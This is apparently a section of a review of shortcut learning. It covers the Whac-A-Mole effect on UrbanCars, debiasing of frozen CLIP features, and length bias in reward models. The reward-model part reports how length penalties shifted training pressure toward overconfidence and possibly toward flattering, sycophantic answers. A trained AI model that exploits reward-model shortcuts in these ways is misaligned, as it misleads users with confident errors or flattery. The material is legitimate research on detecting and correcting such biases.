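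The two shortcuts, background and object, each match the label in 95% of the training images and are independent given the label. Both therefore match it in 90.25% of the images, and neither does in 0.25%. The test set has equal numbers of images for all eight combinations of car, background and object.

Li and colleagues report how far accuracy falls below its in-distribution level when only the background, only the object, or both conflict with the label. In the table, balanced subsampling means discarding images until all the labelled groups are the same size.

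| Training | Shortcut labels used | In-distribution accuracy | Background conflicts | Object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Balanced subsampling | background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Balanced subsampling | object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Balanced subsampling | both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Group DRO | background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
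| Group DRO | object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

Removing one shortcut made the gap for the other shortcut two to four times as large. Li and colleagues named this effect after Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which another mole pops up after the player hits one.

Labelling both shortcuts narrows all the gaps, but balancing then discards almost all of the images. With one 95% shortcut, a fully balanced subset keeps 10% of the images. With two it keeps 1%, and with three it would keep 0.1%. This probably explains why subsampling with both labels reached only 71.1% in-distribution accuracy.

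Methods that guess which examples conflict with a shortcut have a different problem, because the network learns the two shortcuts at different times. After one pass through the data, its predictions matched the background in 82.6% of balanced validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. When Just Train Twice took its error set after one pass, it reduced the background gap to 8.1 points but increased the object gap to 13.3. When it took the error set after two passes, the background gap was 23.3 points and the object gap was 5.3.

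### Lost support or stronger reliance

A wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model relies more on the remaining shortcut. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, derives another explanation from the rule for adding logits. In the model, all the shortcuts and the core part are independent given the label, and training on edited images removes some of the shortcuts completely. If the core part indicates the right label, the logit for that label is

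core logit + logits of remaining shortcuts that agree − logits of remaining shortcuts that conflict.

The classifier is right when this sum is positive. Suppose the core part is right 90% of the time, which gives it a logit of 2.20, and each shortcut agrees with the label 95% of the time, which gives it 2.94. The sums are then:

| Conflicting with the label | Nothing removed | Background removed | Both removed |
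|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.09 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Background | 2.20 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Object | 2.20 | −0.75 | 2.20 |
| Both | −3.69 | −0.75 | 2.20 |

Removing the background makes the classifier fail on images where only the object conflicts. The object's logit stays at 2.94, but without the background, the core part's logit is too small to outweigh it.

On this account, once the background has no influence, accuracy should be the same whether the object conflicts alone or together with the background. In the results of Li and colleagues, balanced subsampling on background labels left a gap of 36.4 points when the object conflicted alone and 35.8 when both conflicted. With subsampling on object labels, the gap was 60.2 points when the background conflicted alone and 62.4 when both did. Group DRO does not fit as well, probably because it only partly removed the labelled shortcut. But with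 either method, the gap when both shortcuts conflict was smaller than with ordinary training, so much of the Whac-A-Mole effect in these experiments may come from losing the support of the mitigated shortcut.

Some cases look like stronger reliance. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another, increased the background gap from 15.3 to 45.0 points and the gap when both shortcuts conflict with the label from 69.2 to 86.5. Lost support from the object can't explain the second increase, because the object gives no support when it conflicts with the label.

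Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet, where many training images of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to every validation image reduced the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training on images with altered textures seemed to increase reliance on the watermark. Adding the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points with this training and by 30 points without it, but this is a difference of only three images, because ImageNet has 50 validation images per class.

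### Removing some of the shortcuts

Alavi proves that, in this model, removing more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower the accuracy of individual groups. Removing them all isn't always necessary, because the classifier is right on every group once the core logit exceeds the sum of the remaining shortcuts' logits. If the core part in the example were right 96% of the time, its logit would be 3.18, and removing either shortcut would be enough.

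Experiments with real photographs followed the same pattern. Alavi added a watermark to Waterbirds as a second shortcut and trained networks on images with new backgrounds, new watermarks or both. Worst-group accuracy was 66.5% with ordinary training, 93.4% after removing the background, 85.8% after removing the watermark and 98.2% after removing both. Removing the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark conflicted.

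One prediction failed in a test with cats, dogs and four artificial shortcuts. Once Alavi had removed every conflicting shortcut from a group, further removals should not have changed its accuracy, but they lowered it by 8.5 points on average. The core part was weak in this test and supported only about 73% accuracy, so the agreeing shortcuts had been correcting some of its errors.

Edited images can also introduce errors of their own. If an edit accidentally changes the bird and the image keeps its old label, the core part becomes less reliable in training. For a core part that is right with probability p, Alavi derives the largest share of such edits that still leaves every group correct:

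δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1),

where R is the sum of the remaining shortcuts' logits and σ turns a logit into a probability. With p = 96% and one 95% shortcut remaining, δ* is about 1%. With no shortcuts remaining it is 50%. In the Waterbirds experiment, 5% of bad edits reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4% when only the background had been replaced.

On UrbanCars, Alavi's method reached 94.1% worst-group accuracy using exact replacements for backgrounds and objects, compared with 86.9% for Deep Feature Reweighting and 80.5% for group DRO. Its accuracy dropped to 72.0% with edits from an image generator, because many of those edits failed to change the shortcut. Li and colleagues had earlier trained a separate last layer for each kind of edit, plus a classifier that sets each layer's weight. This narrowed the accuracy gap for images where both shortcuts conflict with the label to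 5.9 points, but it requires a list of the shortcuts.

### Debiasing frozen CLIP features

CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions. It turns each image or text into a list of numbers, called features, which many applications use without training CLIP further. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) used UrbanCars to test several ways of removing shortcuts from these frozen features.

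One of them, PRISM, gives a language model the class names and asks which attributes might be spurious. It then generates sentences for every combination of class and attribute, and learns a projection of CLIP's features that gives similar features to sentences differing only in a spurious attribute. Mertia and colleagues classified the projected images both by training a linear classifier and by choosing the class whose text description had the most similar features. The table gives accuracy on the worst group in which both shortcuts conflict.

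| Method | Linear classifier | Matching to text |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 38.71% | 0.00% |
| PRISM | 3.23% | 1.61% |
| PRISM, given the true shortcuts | 17.74% | 30.65% |
| FairerCLIP | 8.06% | 58.06% |
| SEM | – | 61.29% |
| Mertia and colleagues | 81.18% | 81.18% |

A language model can infer that trucks often appear on country roads. The second shortcut is harder to infer, since it exists only because the dataset's creators pasted objects next to the cars. But even with both shortcuts named, PRISM still performed worse than the untreated linear classifier.

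Mertia and colleagues think this is partly because the two shortcuts overlap in CLIP's features. They represented each shortcut by a direction derived from its text descriptions, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.58, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Removing one direction therefore leaves √(1 − 0.58²), or about 81%, of the other's length, which a classifier can still use.

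The overlap can't be the whole explanation, because a projection that removed both directions would leave neither, whatever the angle between them. Mertia and colleagues also suggest that the projection removes information about the car, which would fit the fall in overall accuracy from 81.18% without debiasing to 67.94% for PRISM with the true shortcuts. The type of classifier matters too. Under the text rule, PRISM with the true shortcuts did far better than no debiasing. Matching to text involves no training on the biased images, whereas a linear classifier can relearn any trace of a shortcut that the projection leaves behind.

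Their own method needs only class labels. It starts from pairs of images that belong to different classes but have very similar features. Of all 16 million such cross-class pairs in UrbanCars, 18.1% share at least one shortcut. Of the 986 most similar pairs, 94.8% do, and 47.6% share both. The method then learns a linear map of the features that minimises

average of max(0, sᵢⱼ − m₁) over these pairs + average of max(0, m₂ − sᵢⱼ) over dissimilar pairs from the same class,

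where sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of images i and j after mapping, and m₁ and m₂ are chosen limits. The first term pushes look-alikes from different classes apart, and the second pulls unlike members of a class together. In single runs, worst-group accuracy was 83.87% with both terms, 48.39% without the second and 6.45% without the first.

Because the method handles all the shared shortcuts together, it avoids the problem of removing them one at a time. It still needs an outside assumption to identify them, namely that whatever makes images from different classes look alike is spurious. That assumption would fail for two species that really do resemble each other. The gain also depends on the starting features. With DINOv3, a more recent network that learned from images alone, a linear classifier scored 80.65% without the method and 83.87% with it.

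### Length in reward models

Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, learn from comparisons in which people or other models choose the better of two answers. Their best-known shortcut is length. Reward models often score longer answers higher, and language models trained on those scores become wordy.

Length is harder to classify than a background, because a longer answer may be more complete. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, start from a list of measurable features of an answer. A feature φ is spurious if, on a chosen set of test data,

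E[true reward | prompt, all other listed features] does not depend on φ.

This is core sufficiency stated for averages, with the other features as the core part. Whether a feature counts as spurious therefore depends on which other features are listed. Length may be spurious if completeness is listed, but can count as relevant if completeness is left out, because length is then a proxy for it.

Many published corrections subtract the contribution of one feature from the learned reward. In its basic form, the operation is

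new reward = old reward − g × φ,

where g is the coefficient of φ in the best linear approximation of the old reward by all the listed features. On the test data, this sets the coefficient of φ to zero and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. But the language model will go on to produce different answers from those in the test data, and there the features may be related in other ways.

### Why a fixed test set is not enough

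For example, suppose the original language model's answers vary in quality, length and confidence. Each of the three is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and quality and confidence are uncorrelated. The true reward is quality, but the reward model's score is quality + length + confidence.

By the formula that Bhalla and colleagues used, the best final model multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), up to a constant. With β = 1, each feature's average then rises by the sum of its covariances with everything the score contains. Taking length out of the score therefore changes average quality by minus its covariance with length, and likewise for confidence. Lamparth and colleagues have names for the four kinds of result:

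| Covariance of length with quality | Covariance of length with confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.3 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | Harmful bias substitution |
| +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | Overcorrection |

In the two middle rows, confidence rises although its weight in the score is unchanged. Short answers tend to be more confident in those rows, so the reward for length had been lowering confidence.

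The covariances in the table describe the original language model's answers, but a fixed set of answers from other sources looks identical in all four cases. Lamparth and colleagues prove this more generally with a similar construction. They keep the test distribution, reward model, true reward and correction the same, and show that four different original language models lead to the four different results. No score computed on that test distribution can distinguish these models, even if it uses the true reward.

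The theorem shows that such cases exist but doesn't establish how common they are. In the example, test answers drawn from the original language model would reveal the covariances. Fixed benchmarks also have some predictive value in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) in which the benchmark accuracy of ten reward models had a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.75 with how well the resulting language models performed.

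### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

To look for substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on the scores of an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They subtracted λ points from the score for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer, and trained four copies at each of three values of λ. TriviaQA consists of open-ended factual questions, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions.

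| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Calibration error measures the mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. The strongest penalty also made confidence less predictive of which answers were correct. The models were no more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user questioned it.

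Lamparth and colleagues classify the result at λ = 8 as harmful bias substitution. The harm is clear, but its size is uncertain, since the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 29% to 52%. The evidence that training pressure moved from length to confidence is weaker. Stated confidence rose by 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the overconfidence came from the drop in accuracy. Without the small rise in confidence, the same result would look like overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues propose testing whether the reward model favours confident answers to the same prompt when length is held constant. The experiment covers only one language model, one reward model and one set of prompts.

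Other results make substitution plausible. Among 14,375 answers to people whom other readers had judged to be at fault in a personal conflict they described, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A penalty on length could therefore favour flattery. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a different side effect. After the training comparisons were reweighted to correct a reward model's biases, the model's accuracy on one set of safety questions fell by 44 points. The paper traces this drop to reduced weight on comparisons in which a long, helpful answer beats a short refusal.

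Averages over many prompts can also hide a failed correction. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all prompts in a general set of instructions, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But training compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four newer models favoured shorter answers after the correction. For three of them, the correlation was stronger than it had been before.

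### What would count as success

A second theorem gives a sufficient remedy, which is to train one language model with the old reward and another with the new one, then compare their answers on true reward and on every listed spurious feature. These measurements identify which of the four results has occurred because they are the quantities that define those results. They are hard to obtain, since true reward is rarely observable and a shortcut missing from the list can still grow unnoticed.

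Lamparth and colleagues recommend a short training run, or a test that needs less compute and picks the highest-scoring of several answers, with at least two different original language models. They advise tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed had all this evidence. Five lowered true reward in at least one setting, two of them only in the new tests by Lamparth and colleagues. Another twelve improved the trained language model's answers but lacked measurements of all the other relevant features. The other thirteen had no suitable before-and-after measure of answer quality. Most of these methods may still work, but the evidence is incomplete.

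### Causal corrections

Subtracting a feature's linear contribution removes its association with the reward, which may differ from its causal effect. Some newer methods target the causal effect instead. Lamparth and colleagues describe one, a data augmentation method that Liu and colleagues (not the group behind Just Train Twice) published in 2025. It pairs each prompt with answers written for other prompts and labels those answers as the losers.

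A long, well-formatted answer to the wrong question then loses to a short answer to the right one. This discourages the reward model from relying on length, formatting or any other quality that doesn't depend on the prompt. Nobody has to name each shortcut, which helps when there are many. However, clear writing doesn't depend on the prompt either, so these comparisons don't train the reward model to favor it.

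The method's guarantee holds only if its assumed causal diagram is right and an answer written for another prompt is worse. Ng and colleagues' identifiability theorem also depends on an assumed causal structure. Preference comparisons alone can't confirm such assumptions.
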